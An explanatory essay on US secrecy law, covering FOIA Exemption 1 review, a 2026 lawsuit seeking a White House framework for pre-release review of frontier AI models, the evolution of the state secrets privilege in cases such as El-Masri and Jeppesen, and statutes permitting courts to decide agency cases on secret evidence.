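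Roberts's objections were reasonable. Governments often change their negotiating positions, and 33 foreign governments had been free to read the page for years. But it is easy to imagine a foreign negotiator quoting the page back at an American one, and that is enough under the plausibility test. After this case, it is hard to see what evidence a requester could produce against a prediction that is coherent but not very specific. If a judge can reject such a prediction only when it makes no sense, reading the document will seldom change the result.

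### How often requesters win

In *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards* (2002), Paul Verkuil found that federal district courts ruled against the agency in about 10% of FOIA cases in the 1990s. They rejected roughly half of the disability benefit decisions they reviewed, although judges are supposed to defer to the Social Security Administration's findings in those cases. If the legal standard determined the results, one would expect agencies to lose more often in FOIA cases, where courts owe them less deference.

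The comparison is limited because Verkuil's FOIA figure covers all nine exemptions and omits records that agencies release during a lawsuit to avoid a ruling. Those records are often the main thing a requester gets. Still, there is little reason to think that requesters do better than average under Exemption 1, where judges feel least qualified.

*The Washington Post* sued for records of the failed attempt in April 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Defense Department withheld about 2,000 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages. Judge Louis Oberdorfer was unwilling to read them all or to take the department's word for what they contained, so he appointed an outside lawyer as special master to choose a representative sample and set out the arguments for and against releasing each document in it. The government tried to stop the appointment, but in 1988 the D.C. Circuit let it stand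 because of the unusual scale of the case, on the understanding that Oberdorfer would make the decisions himself.

The special master read the documents and stated the case for releasing them, a role nobody fills in the ordinary procedure. Judges have seldom appointed one since, because doing so takes time and money and agencies dislike giving an outsider access to their secrets.

### The White House framework for frontier AI models

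In 2026 these rules came up in a FOIA suit about the government's oversight of AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for classified tests to identify "covered frontier models" and for a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer would give the government exclusive access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" would then get it before the general public.

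Ten days later the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a directive to the AI company Anthropic and gave it ninety minutes to comply. In response, Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies share information about software vulnerabilities. On 3 August an unnamed official told reporters that the framework was finished but that the White House would not publish it. The official said the White House did not have to broadcast information to everyone "just because things are unclassified".

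Four days later, Protect Democracy, a non-partisan advocacy group, asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export control bureau for the complete text of the framework. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked who was taking part in the framework and in GOLD EAGLE, on what terms, and under what legal authority. None of the agencies had produced anything by 1 September, when the group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington.

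The group also asked for a preliminary injunction ordering the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in support of that motion, draws on press reports and contains most of what outsiders knew about the framework. The framework covered closed models whose capabilities could pose a risk to national security, without clearly defining either part of that test, and excluded open models. During the 30-day review, the developer's own employees would get only restricted access to the model. White House officials went through the framework's text with selected companies on 4 August.

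Several people told the court why they needed to read it. Josh Becker, a California state senator, was working on a bill to set AI standards and wrote that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Arthur Rothrock, whose legal software company had lost access to the two Anthropic models without notice in June, said he could not tell whether the next model he built on might be suspended too. Griff Bohm, an investor in AI safety companies, supported government review before release, but he objected that investors cannot put a price on an unknown rule, as they can on a burdensome one.

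Outside the lawsuit, more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics also asked the White House to publish its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

The science office responded quickly with 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI commentator Gary Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except a few names. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents.

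In a letter of 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office said the government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, on its AI pre-release review framework and would release none of them, even in part. A Vaughn index was attached to the letter, and the AI news site Bot Mutiny reviewed it in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
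|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (privileged) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

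The index lists no document setting out the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy asked for them. Either no such document exists or the agencies did not find it. The group could challenge the search as well as the exemptions.

### Is the framework properly classified?

When Protect Democracy sued, it assumed that the framework was not classified. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group "does not seek classified information" and sets aside the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It points out that Trump had ordered a classified process for the benchmarks but had not asked for a classified framework. The group's September filings therefore don't answer the government's October claim.

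The government's claim has some basis. Obama's classification order covers the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and seven pages about testing dangerous models might well describe what the government looks for or how it protects a model during the review. Both would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. If an official swears to something like this, the trade case suggests that a judge will probably accept it for those passages.

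The government still has to explain why the anonymous official implied on 3 August, three days after the date on the document, that the framework was unclassified. A court would not treat an unattributed comment as an official disclosure of the framework's contents. But the comment could count as evidence against a sworn statement that the document was classified all along, and contrary evidence is one reason a court may decline to give an affidavit substantial weight.

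The government could reply that it classified the framework later. Obama's order permits this even after somebody has requested a document under FOIA, if the information has not been officially released to the public. But officials must then consider each document individually, with the personal participation or under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. The date of classification and the name of the person responsible are therefore important, and a judge can check both without knowing anything about AI.

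In 1994, Leslie Weatherhead, a lawyer in Washington state, requested a letter that the British Home Office had sent to the Justice Department about an extradition. The State Department classified the letter only after he requested it. The trial judge read it in camera and was sure that he could not release it. The federal appeals court in San Francisco disagreed in 1998 and ordered the letter's release. While the government's appeal was before the Supreme Court, it emerged that a British consul had revealed the letter's contents years earlier. The government handed the letter over, and the justices vacated the appeals court's ruling because nothing was left to decide.

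The White House's meeting with companies on 4 August raises a similar difficulty. Officials may share classified information only with people who hold a clearance, have signed a secrecy agreement and need to know the information. Some employees of AI labs have clearances, so the meeting may have followed these rules. But if uncleared executives read the text, the government would have to explain why it treated the document so much less strictly in August than in October. The same applies to the 28 messages to AI labs, all of which the government says contain classified information.

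In the letter, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, the government predicts "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the three levels of damage in Obama's order. This may just be careless drafting in an unsworn letter, but the affidavit will need to be more exact.

The government's weakest claim is that it can't release a single line of the document. Trump published the 30 days of access, the trusted partners and the voluntary character of the scheme in his June order. It is hard to see how repeating those facts could damage national security, and the government has now disclosed the document's title as well. In its *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026), filed in a different FOIA suit, the government also defended withholding a whole memorandum under the same three exemptions and argued that no part of it was reasonably separable. But a set of terms for private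 companies to follow is likely to contain more harmless material than most secret memoranda.

### The exemptions that don't depend on classification

If Exemption 1 fails, the government can still rely on other exemptions. For Exemption 3 it cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the federal government. Congress wanted companies to report attacks and software flaws without fear that competitors would read the reports. The framework, however, went from the government to the companies. Some passages might repeat protected information, but the statute does not obviously cover the rules of a review programme.

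Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government invokes three privileges under it, for presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. The deliberative privilege fits the framework poorly because the White House has said the text was final. Sharing the text with companies also complicates the use of Exemption 5, which covers only "inter-agency or intra-agency" documents.

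The privilege for presidential communications is stronger, since it can cover final documents as well as drafts. Protect Democracy lost an earlier case over this privilege, in which it sought a memo by the deputy director of the National Security Agency documenting a March 2017 phone call from Trump to the agency's director. According to the case-summary site Midpage, the trial judge read the memo in camera, upheld the privilege and refused to order the release of any part. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2021.

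A document written for outside companies is more like the directive in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013) than like a private phone call. In that case, a requester sought an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, and Judge Ellen Huvelle read it and ordered its release. Officials had circulated the directive well beyond the president's close advisers as a guide to what agencies should do, and she compared the government's position to governing by "secret law".

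The draft executive order dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version. It includes discussion between the Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal advice, so the government will probably be able to withhold this one. But the government named this draft as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If it is the only such record, the agencies either wrote no final legal analysis of either programme or have not found it.

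The government defends withholding the trusted partners' names partly on grounds of business confidentiality, saying it derived them from customer lists that companies gave the Cyber Director in confidence. Customer lists are a standard example of what Exemption 4 protects. Protect Democracy could answer that the government's choice of whom to approve is its own information, even if the candidates came from a company's list. A court might treat the approvals separately from the list, but only if it could disclose the approved names without revealing the list.

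### Secret rules

Protect Democracy argues more broadly that the government should not regulate by rules that only a small circle can read. In its complaint, it argued that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that companies left out of the programme can't know why, and that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The last point goes beyond FOIA, because a developer challenging a decision under the APA would have trouble showing that the government had departed from its own framework if the developer had no copy of it.

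FOIA gives this argument some support. It requires agencies to publish their general rules and make their policy statements available without being asked. For the same reason, in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let an agency use Exemption 5 to withhold decisions that functioned as its working law. The government may argue that a voluntary framework is not law because it binds nobody. Protect Democracy doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice, and the order to Anthropic in June gives companies a reason to cooperate whatever the framework is called.

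The argument is much weaker against Exemption 1. Congress applied the exemptions to the publication duties too, and it wrote no exception for classified rules. In 2014, in the best-known case about secret law, the federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to release a legal memo on killing an American citizen, Anwar al-Awlaki, in a drone strike. The court ruled that the government had waived its right to withhold the memo because officials had already explained much of the reasoning in public. It did not hold that the public has a right to read classified law. Officials have so far said much less about the AI framework, which has protected their legal position.

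There are reasons to hide the benchmarks, which Protect Democracy agreed not to pursue. If the exact tests were public, developers could train a model to pass them without making it any safer, and a foreign government could learn which capabilities worry American officials most. It is harder to find a security reason for hiding how a company applies, how long the review takes, or what the company can do if it disagrees with the result.

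No ruling on the exemptions was publicly known by early December 2026. The next step would normally be for the government to file sworn declarations and ask for judgment on the papers. Under *Ray v. Turner*, the judge can read the framework in private if she has any doubt about those declarations. She would have seven pages to read, compared with the 14,000 Oberdorfer had to deal with.

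## How the privilege came to end whole lawsuits, 1978 to 2011

In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold one accident report from the widows and sent their case back to the trial judge. The privilege looked like a rule of evidence, under which a party denied a document could proceed with its other evidence. Over the following decades, judges also began using it to end entire lawsuits, sometimes before the defendant had answered the complaint.

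Courts that dismissed whole lawsuits relied partly on a footnote in *Reynolds*. In it, Vinson cited *Totten*, the case about Lincoln's spy, as one that a court could dismiss at the outset because it was "so obvious that the action should never prevail over the privilege." He was describing a rare kind of case. In the 1970s, however, congressional investigators exposed widespread spying on Americans, and some of the targets brought lawsuits in which nearly all the important facts were secret.

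In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, listed three situations in which a successful claim of privilege ends a case:

1. The plaintiff cannot prove the basic elements of the claim without the secret evidence.
2. The defendant has a valid defence but cannot present it without the secret evidence.
3. The two sides might manage without the secret evidence, but it is so entangled with everything else that litigating the case would create an unacceptable risk of disclosure.

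Any plaintiff who can't prove a claim loses, so dismissing a case for lack of evidence is not very new. Dismissing one because of the risk of disclosure is a much bigger step, since a plaintiff can then lose even with all the evidence needed to prove the claim.

### Surveillance that nobody could prove

In *Halkin v. Helms*, opponents of the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, other agencies and three telegraph companies over the interception of their international messages. Under two programmes, Minaret and Shamrock, the NSA had searched messages for names on watchlists, which included about 1,200 Americans. The trial judge dismissed the claims about Minaret but let those about Shamrock continue because so much about it was already public.

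The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1978 and held that the privilege covered both programmes. The public knew about Shamrock but not whose messages the NSA had picked up. The judges compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of harmless-looking pieces. If the NSA admitted to intercepting one person's telegrams and not another's, a foreign government might work out which channels the agency was watching.

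The protesters had some evidence that the CIA had targeted them, as Elsea and Liu note. In 1982 the court decided that this was not enough, because a name on a watchlist did not prove that anyone had intercepted a message. Only the government knew whether it had intercepted any, and it did not have to disclose it. The judges accepted that this could leave real violations without a remedy, and wrote that any remedy would have to come from Congress.

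The mosaic argument is reasonable for a list of intercepted messages, which could reveal a good deal about how the NSA works. But it is hard to know where the argument stops applying, since almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others.

### Losing to a secret defence

The FBI turned Daniel Molerio down for a job. He claimed it rejected him because of his father's ties to socialist organisations, in violation of the First Amendment. The FBI replied that it had a lawful reason but that the reason was a state secret. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit examined the FBI's explanation in camera, accepted it and ended the case.

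Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion. He thought it would make a mockery of justice to let a jury guess at the FBI's motive when the judges already knew the guess would be wrong. His worry was sensible, but acting on it changed what the privilege does. In *Reynolds* neither side could use the secret report, but in Molerio's case the judges used the secret to rule for the government. Molerio never got to argue that the FBI's reason was false or an excuse.

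### Too risky to litigate

The Fourth Circuit did the most to develop the practice of dismissing suits because litigating them risked disclosing secrets. It hears appeals from Virginia and Maryland, where the CIA and the NSA have their headquarters. In 1980 it ended a contractor's suit over a classified Navy contract because the contractor's lawyers would have every reason to probe as close to the secrets as the judge allowed. In 2005 it ended a race discrimination suit by Jeffrey Sterling, a covert CIA officer. To show that the agency had treated him worse than his colleagues, Sterling would have needed the assignments and performance reviews of other operatives, and witnesses whose identities were secret.

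Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent, brought the best-known of these cases. He alleged that Macedonian police had detained him on 31 December 2003 and handed him to the CIA 23 days later. The CIA flew him to a prison near Kabul, where he was beaten and held in a small, filthy cell. According to El-Masri, CIA officers realised early on that they had the wrong man, and their director, George Tenet, knew by April 2004. In late May the CIA left him in a remote part of Albania. He sued Tenet, unnamed CIA employees and three companies that he said had supplied the aircraft and crew.

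Much of El-Masri's account was public by the time the court heard his appeal. A draft report for the Council of Europe had found it substantially accurate, and President Bush had acknowledged that the CIA held and questioned terrorism suspects abroad. El-Masri argued that a trial about such well-known events could do no harm.

In *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), the Fourth Circuit held that the question was whether the parties could litigate El-Masri's case without exposing secrets, not whether people could discuss it in general terms. To hold Tenet personally liable, El-Masri would have to show how a CIA director supervises such operations and what his staff tell him. To win against the companies, he would have to prove that they had secret contracts with the CIA. The defendants would have the same problem, since a CIA officer who had been doing something else at the time would have to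 say what it was.

This point is fair about Tenet but less convincing about the prison, since the government could in principle have admitted that its officers had held El-Masri and argued only about who should pay. However, he had sued individuals and companies, and they were entitled to defend themselves.

El-Masri had also proposed a closed trial, at which the judge and El-Masri's lawyers, once they had security clearances, would see the secret evidence. The court answered that *Reynolds* ruled this out, quoting Vinson's warning that a judge should not insist on examining privileged evidence even alone in chambers. This stretches Vinson's words, because he was explaining how a judge should decide whether the privilege applies and said little about how to try a case once it does. The judges had read a classified CIA declaration, which they called crucial to their decision, so they could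 clearly handle some secrets safely. Giving secrets to El-Masri's lawyers would have gone further, but the Fourth Circuit never weighed how dangerous that would be.

El-Masri complained that the government could escape review merely by asserting the privilege. The court disagreed, because a judge has to be persuaded that the secrets are real and central to the case. It also rejected his view that judges should relax the privilege when they suspect serious misconduct, saying that judges have no "roving writ to ferret out and strike down executive excess".

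In December 2012 the European Court of Human Rights upheld El-Masri's account in a case against Macedonia and ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000. The ruling shows that a court could establish what had happened to him without the CIA's files. It doesn't prove that the American case could have gone ahead safely, because the European court didn't have to decide whether any particular American was liable.

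### Two answers in Jeppesen

Five other men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a flight-planning company owned by Boeing. They alleged that it had arranged the flights on which the CIA took them to Morocco, Egypt, Afghanistan and elsewhere to be tortured. A former employee swore that a senior manager had called these "the torture flights" and said they paid very well. Before Jeppesen had filed an answer, the government joined the case and asked the trial judge to dismiss it, which he did.

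In April 2009 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel revived the suit. *Appeals Court Curbs Use of State Secrets Privilege* (Aftergood, 2009) describes how the panel distinguished between evidence and information. In the panel's view, the government could withhold a particular piece of secret evidence but could not put a whole subject off limits. A court could dismiss the case only if it found specific evidence privileged and the case could not go on without it. The panel also refused to treat every classified fact as a state secret, because a president could then keep embarrassing information out of court by classifying it.

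The full court reheard the case and dismissed it by six votes to five in September 2010. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the panel that classification alone does not make something a state secret, and he did not hold that the existence of the CIA programme was secret. He also assumed that the men might prove their case from public documents, of which they had filed some 1,800 pages. But he concluded that "any plausible effort by Jeppesen to defend" itself would risk exposing secrets. The company would reveal something about how the CIA did or did not work whether it admitted a role, denied one or said it hadn't known what the flights were for.

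Judge Michael Hawkins, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented. He argued that the majority was guessing about evidence nobody had requested, because Jeppesen had not yet said how it would defend itself. He wanted the trial judge to consider the claims one at a time, particularly those that depended only on what Jeppesen should have known from public reports. He trusted trial judges to protect the secrets while they did so.

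Hawkins's approach would at least have shown which secrets actually prevented the case from proceeding. Fisher answered that this could itself be dangerous, because a series of objections to particular questions would reveal where the secrets lay. They disagreed partly about how well lawyers and judges can control a trial, and neither offered much evidence in his opinion.

Fisher listed other ways to help the men. The government could look into their claims and compensate them itself, as it had compensated Japanese Latin Americans interned during the Second World War. Congress could investigate, pass a private bill to pay them, or create a new kind of lawsuit. Each of these steps was up to the government or Congress, and the men could not compel either to act. The Supreme Court declined to hear their case in May 2011.

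### Spies and stealth aircraft

The Supreme Court said little about dismissal for most of this period. In 1981 it applied *Totten*, a case about a spy's contract, to a suit about an agency's legal duties. The plaintiffs wanted the Navy to prepare an environmental impact statement for a site in Hawaii where it might store nuclear weapons. The Navy could not admit or deny that it planned to store them there, so no court could decide whether it had broken the law.

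In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a husband and wife said that they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War in return for a promise of lifelong support, and that the agency had refused to resume their payments after the husband lost his job. The Ninth Circuit had let the case continue under *Reynolds*, reasoning that a judge could examine the evidence before deciding whether it was too secret. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that courts may not hear a claim that depends on a secret spying relationship, even if the plaintiffs present it as a constitutional claim rather than a contract claim. The government need not formally claim the privilege in such a case.

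Six years later the Court applied the same idea to two of the country's largest defence contractors. In 1988 the Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing, to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 the companies were almost two years late. The Navy cancelled the contract for default and demanded back the roughly $1.35 billion it had paid for work it had not accepted. The companies replied that the government already knew a great deal about building stealth aircraft and had wrongly withheld that knowledge from them.

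Ten members of the companies' legal team received clearances for two earlier stealth programmes, and four of them could see even the most sensitive parts. This did not prevent leaks. In March 1993 a former Navy official, answering questions from both sides, revealed military secrets that neither legal team was authorised to know. Lawyers circulated copies of his testimony and quoted it in public filings for a month before security officers noticed. More secrets came out at another deposition in July. The trial court then stopped the companies from seeking further evidence about what the government knew. It later concluded that any ruling on that defence, with so many facts hidden, "would be a sham". (This is probably the best evidence for Fisher's view in *Jeppesen* that a trial can expose secrets even when everyone has taken precautions.)

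Lower courts nonetheless let the government pursue its own claim and ruled that the companies had defaulted. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), Scalia, by now a justice, wrote for a unanimous Court that this was unfair. The government could not win on its claim if secrecy prevented the companies from presenting a plausible defence to it. The Court left both sides where they had been on the day the companies sued, so the Navy could not recover its $1.35 billion and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion a court had once awarded them.

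Scalia treated the case as a contract dispute, and courts have long refused to help either side enforce a promise that is contrary to public policy. He thought companies doing secret work must have accepted the risk that no court could settle a dispute over it. That reasoning does not apply to someone like El-Masri, who had made no such agreement. Leaving the parties as they are also favors whoever already has the money. It helped the contractors here, but it would not help an employee who had lost a job.

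The Court had assumed that the government had a duty to share its knowledge and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether that duty existed. That left the Navy some chance of recovering its money. The companies settled in 2014 for $400 million.

### Misleading the court in *Horn v. Huddle*

In all these cases, judges relied on what officials told them about the secrets. Richard Horn's lawsuit shows what can happen when officials are wrong. Horn, a Drug Enforcement Administration agent in Burma, believed that other American officials had eavesdropped on his phone calls in 1993. He sued Franklin Huddle, the senior diplomat at the embassy, and Arthur Brown, the CIA's station chief. Court staff labelled the case "SEALED v. SEALED" and kept it out of the public docket.

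Judge Royce Lamberth dismissed the suit in July 2004. A redacted copy of his order reached the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracked government secrecy. According to FAS's *SEALED v. SEALED*, Horn had asked Lamberth to apply the procedures that criminal courts use for classified evidence. Lamberth refused, reasoning that the privilege would then no longer be absolute.

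In 2007 the D.C. Circuit revived Horn's claim against Huddle. It held that a court may dismiss a case because of a secret defence only if the defence is valid, not just plausible, and that the trial judge must check this against the secret evidence. But it upheld the dismissal of the claim against Brown, because his identity as a covert officer was a state secret.

Brown's cover had in fact ended in 2002. The government did not tell the court until 2008, and it emerged that CIA lawyers had known for some time. Lamberth ruled in 2009 that the court had been defrauded, and he brought Brown back into the case. When the CIA made a new claim of privilege, he declined to give it the usual deference and ordered the government to let the lawyers in the case use classified information they already knew. The government appealed, then agreed to pay Horn $3 million. Lamberth approved the settlement in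 March 2010 and, as part of it, withdrew his order about the lawyers.

The fraud claim in *Herring* had failed over the meaning of a vague statement, but whether an officer is still under cover is a factual question. A judge could have asked the CIA for a current answer in 2004 without second-guessing anyone's judgment about national security.

### Counting the claims

Nobody knows exactly how often the government has claimed the privilege. William Weaver, a professor at the University of Texas at El Paso, said in June 2006 that the Bush administration had claimed it more often than any other administration, 19 to 21 times "depending on how you count it".

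In *State Secrets and Executive Power* (2005), Weaver and the political scientist Robert Pallitto examined reported court decisions since *Reynolds* and found that judges had asked to see the documents in fewer than a third of the cases. Since 1989 they had done so in only five of 23 cases, and they had seldom rejected a claim outright.

This method misses the many rulings that are never published, sealed cases such as Horn's, and cases that plaintiffs settle or drop before a judge rules. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, searched court filings more widely for *The Shadow of State Secrets* (2010) and found more than 100 cases between 2001 and 2009 in which the government had invoked the privilege. That is several times Weaver's figure, though it covers a longer period.

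Even a complete count of claims would be hard to interpret, because a claim covering one document counts the same as one that ends a case. There were also more lawsuits about secret programmes after 2001, so a rise in claims needn't mean that officials had become quicker to make them. In *State Secrets and the Limits of National Security Litigation* (2007), the law professor Robert Chesney compared published decisions across several decades and found little sign that the Bush administration was using the privilege in new kinds of cases or asking for more drastic results. The studies suggest that judges usually accept the government's claims, but cannot show how many of those claims were justified.

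### Holder's policy and the failed bill

On 23 September 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced a new policy for the Justice Department, which represents agencies in court. An agency that wants to claim the privilege must show that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "significant harm" to national defence or foreign relations. A committee of senior department officials reviews the request, and the attorney general must approve it personally. The department promised not to defend claims made to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. It also promised to refer credible allegations of wrongdoing to an inspector general if the privilege keeps them out of court.

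Under the policy, lawyers outside the agency review the claim before a judge does, and the agency must identify a more specific harm than *Reynolds* requires. The Ninth Circuit welcomed the attorney general's involvement. But the department that reviews the claim also defends the lawsuit, and plaintiffs can't enforce the policy. In *Jeppesen*, officials reviewed the Bush administration's claim under the new standards and maintained it.

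Holder had also promised to tailor claims narrowly so that cases could continue where possible. FAS's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case*, published in 2014, reports no known case in which the department had done this. In the case it describes, a challenge to the no-fly list, Judge Anthony Trenga read the disputed documents and refused to dismiss the suit because neither side needed them to argue about fair procedure. The lack of known examples is only weak evidence against the policy, because outsiders would rarely hear about a claim the department had talked an agency out of making.

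Members of Congress from both parties wanted judges to check the government's secrecy claims. Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter introduced the State Secrets Protection Act in January 2008, and supporters reintroduced it in both houses in 2009. The bill would have required judges to examine the evidence itself as well as the government's description of it. It would also have required the government to supply an unclassified substitute, such as a summary, where possible. If the government refused in a suit against it, the judge would have decided the issue the evidence concerned in the plaintiff's favor, much as Maris had wanted in 1951.

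Supporters of the bill pointed out that judges already handled classified material in criminal trials and FOIA cases, and that the *Reynolds* accident report might have come out decades earlier if a judge had read it. Attorney General Michael Mukasey opposed the bill in 2008 and warned of a veto. He argued that it would let judges overrule the executive branch on matters they were poorly placed to assess, and that the Constitution did not allow Congress to give them that power.

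The constitutional objection depends on where the privilege comes from. Hawkins called it "a judicial construct without foundation in the Constitution", which would leave Congress free to change it. The Fourth Circuit thought the privilege had "a firm foundation in the Constitution" because presidents need secrecy to carry out their military and diplomatic duties. Even on that view, Congress may still be able to change some details of the privilege, because requiring a judge to read a document interferes with the president much less than requiring its publication.

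Committees in the Senate and the House approved versions of the bill in 2008 and 2009, but neither chamber voted on it. Under the bill, a judge could still have dismissed El-Masri's case if no safe substitute for the evidence was possible and the defendants could not present a valid defence without it. But the judge would have had to examine the evidence first, and could not have dismissed the case just because a trial seemed too risky.

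## Agency decisions reviewed on secret records since 1981

The State Secrets Protection Act would have made judges examine secret evidence before ruling on a claim of privilege. For several kinds of agency decision, Congress has gone much further by letting judges decide the case on secret government evidence that the other side never sees.

This helps an agency that, under *Chenery*, can defend its decision only with secret reasons. But the agency must first admit that it made a decision, which the Navy would not do in the 1981 case about nuclear weapons in Hawaii.

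### Nuclear weapons at West Loch

In the 1970s the Navy decided to move ammunition from around Oahu to a single site, West Loch, and built 48 earth-covered magazines there. It acknowledged that the magazines could hold nuclear weapons, but its regulations barred it from saying whether they did. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to write a detailed impact statement when it proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy had written only a shorter assessment, which found no significant effect. A local peace group and others sued in March 1978, claiming that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident at a site close to three airfields.

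As a compromise, the Ninth Circuit told the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" impact statement about what might happen if nuclear weapons were at West Loch, without admitting that any were. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), Justice William Rehnquist rejected this as "a creature of judicial cloth, not legislative cloth". Congress had made the public's right to see impact statements subject to FOIA, and FOIA's Exemption 1 covered the location of nuclear weapons.

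Rehnquist accepted that NEPA was also meant to make agencies consider the environment before they acted. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it might have to write an impact statement solely for its own use. However, building a site that could hold such weapons did not amount to proposing to store them there. Only the Navy knew whether it had proposed this, and it could not tell the court. Citing *Totten*, Rehnquist concluded that the Navy's compliance with NEPA was "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case".

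Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the Court did not need to rely on *Totten*, because Exemption 1 was enough to defeat the request for documents. He was also firmer than Rehnquist about the Navy's duty. In his view, an agency with a classified plan must still write the impact statement and release any unclassified parts it can separate from the rest.

Neither justice discussed whether a judge could read a secret impact statement to check that the Navy had done its job. William Mendelsohn (1996), in *In Camera Review of Classified Environmental Impact Statements*, argued that judges should do this, and criticised the federal appeals court in New York for refusing in 1989. The case concerned a planned home port on Staten Island for a battleship and its escorts. A congressman who opposed the port had told the plaintiffs about a classified report, from which they concluded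 that the Navy would keep nuclear weapons there. They asked the trial judge to read the Navy's documents in camera. He declined, because a ruling in their favour would itself have revealed that the weapons were coming. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, holding that the plaintiffs could not make out even an initial case.

The trial judge's worry was reasonable, since the secret was a single fact and his ruling might have revealed it. That worry applies much less when the agency's decision is public and only its reasons are secret. A judge who rules that an agency had too little evidence against a company reveals very little about that evidence.

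### Statutes that allow secret evidence

In 1996 Congress let the secretary of state designate foreign terrorist organisations. Banks must freeze a designated group's money, its members may not enter the country, and anyone who knowingly gives it material support commits a crime. The group has 30 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the designation. The judges base their review on the department's record, and the government may add classified information that they read in private, without showing it to the group.

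Congress passed similar provisions for economic sanctions in 2001 and for the review of foreign investments in 2018. Under the investment law, judges receive protected material if they find it necessary to resolve the case. The Commerce Department's export control bureau relies on a regulation, *Judicial review of agency action* (2020), which lets the government show the judge alone its classified reasons for a licensing decision or other action. The bureau added that the regulation doesn't give anyone a right to judicial review.

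The law on supply chains sets out the procedure in most detail. Under a 2018 statute, officials who consider a technology supplier a security risk can order federal agencies to remove its products or exclude it from contracts. The supplier can challenge the order only under section 1327 of *Title 41* of the U.S. Code, which the AI company Anthropic used in 2026 after the Pentagon excluded it. A case under section 1327 goes as follows:

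1. The supplier has 60 days from notice of the order to file a petition in the D.C. Circuit. No other court may hear the claim, apart from the Supreme Court on review.
2. The government files an administrative record containing the information that the official "relied upon".
3. The supplier receives the unclassified part of the record, except for anything that another privilege or statute protects.
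4. Classified information "shall be submitted only to the court ex parte and in camera". The same goes for privileged law enforcement information and material from foreign intelligence surveillance.
5. The judges set the order aside if it is arbitrary and capricious, violates the Constitution, exceeds the official's powers or breaks the required procedure. They also set it aside if it lacks substantial support in the record as a whole "or in classified information submitted to the court".
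6. Afterwards the court returns the record to the government. Any secret information that the judges cite in their decision stays under seal.

Read literally, the word "or" in the fifth step allows the judges to uphold an order on secret evidence alone, even if the public evidence is worthless. Congress used nearly the same words for terrorist designations.

The second step is easier to overlook. In an ordinary APA case, the record includes what the agency considered as well as what it relied on. Suppose an intelligence analyst wrote a memo doubting that the supplier was dangerous, and the official disregarded it. The government could argue that the memo doesn't belong in the record because the official did not rely on it. Ignoring the analyst's doubts might well be arbitrary under *State Farm*, but the judges would struggle to notice if those doubts appeared only in a memo they never received.

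Congress did not provide for a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who could argue the supplier's side in private. It also preserved any privilege the government could already claim, so officials can still try to keep their most sensitive evidence from being used at all. The law expires at the end of 2033.

### Notice and the unclassified evidence

These statutes set out what the government may withhold from the other side. The Fifth Amendment limits that withholding, because it forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts worked out much of how due process applies to secret records in a long dispute over the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group.

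The State Department designated the group a terrorist organisation in 1997. Two years later it added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which it considered the same organisation under another name. It gave neither group warning or a chance to see the evidence beforehand, and both sought review in the D.C. Circuit.

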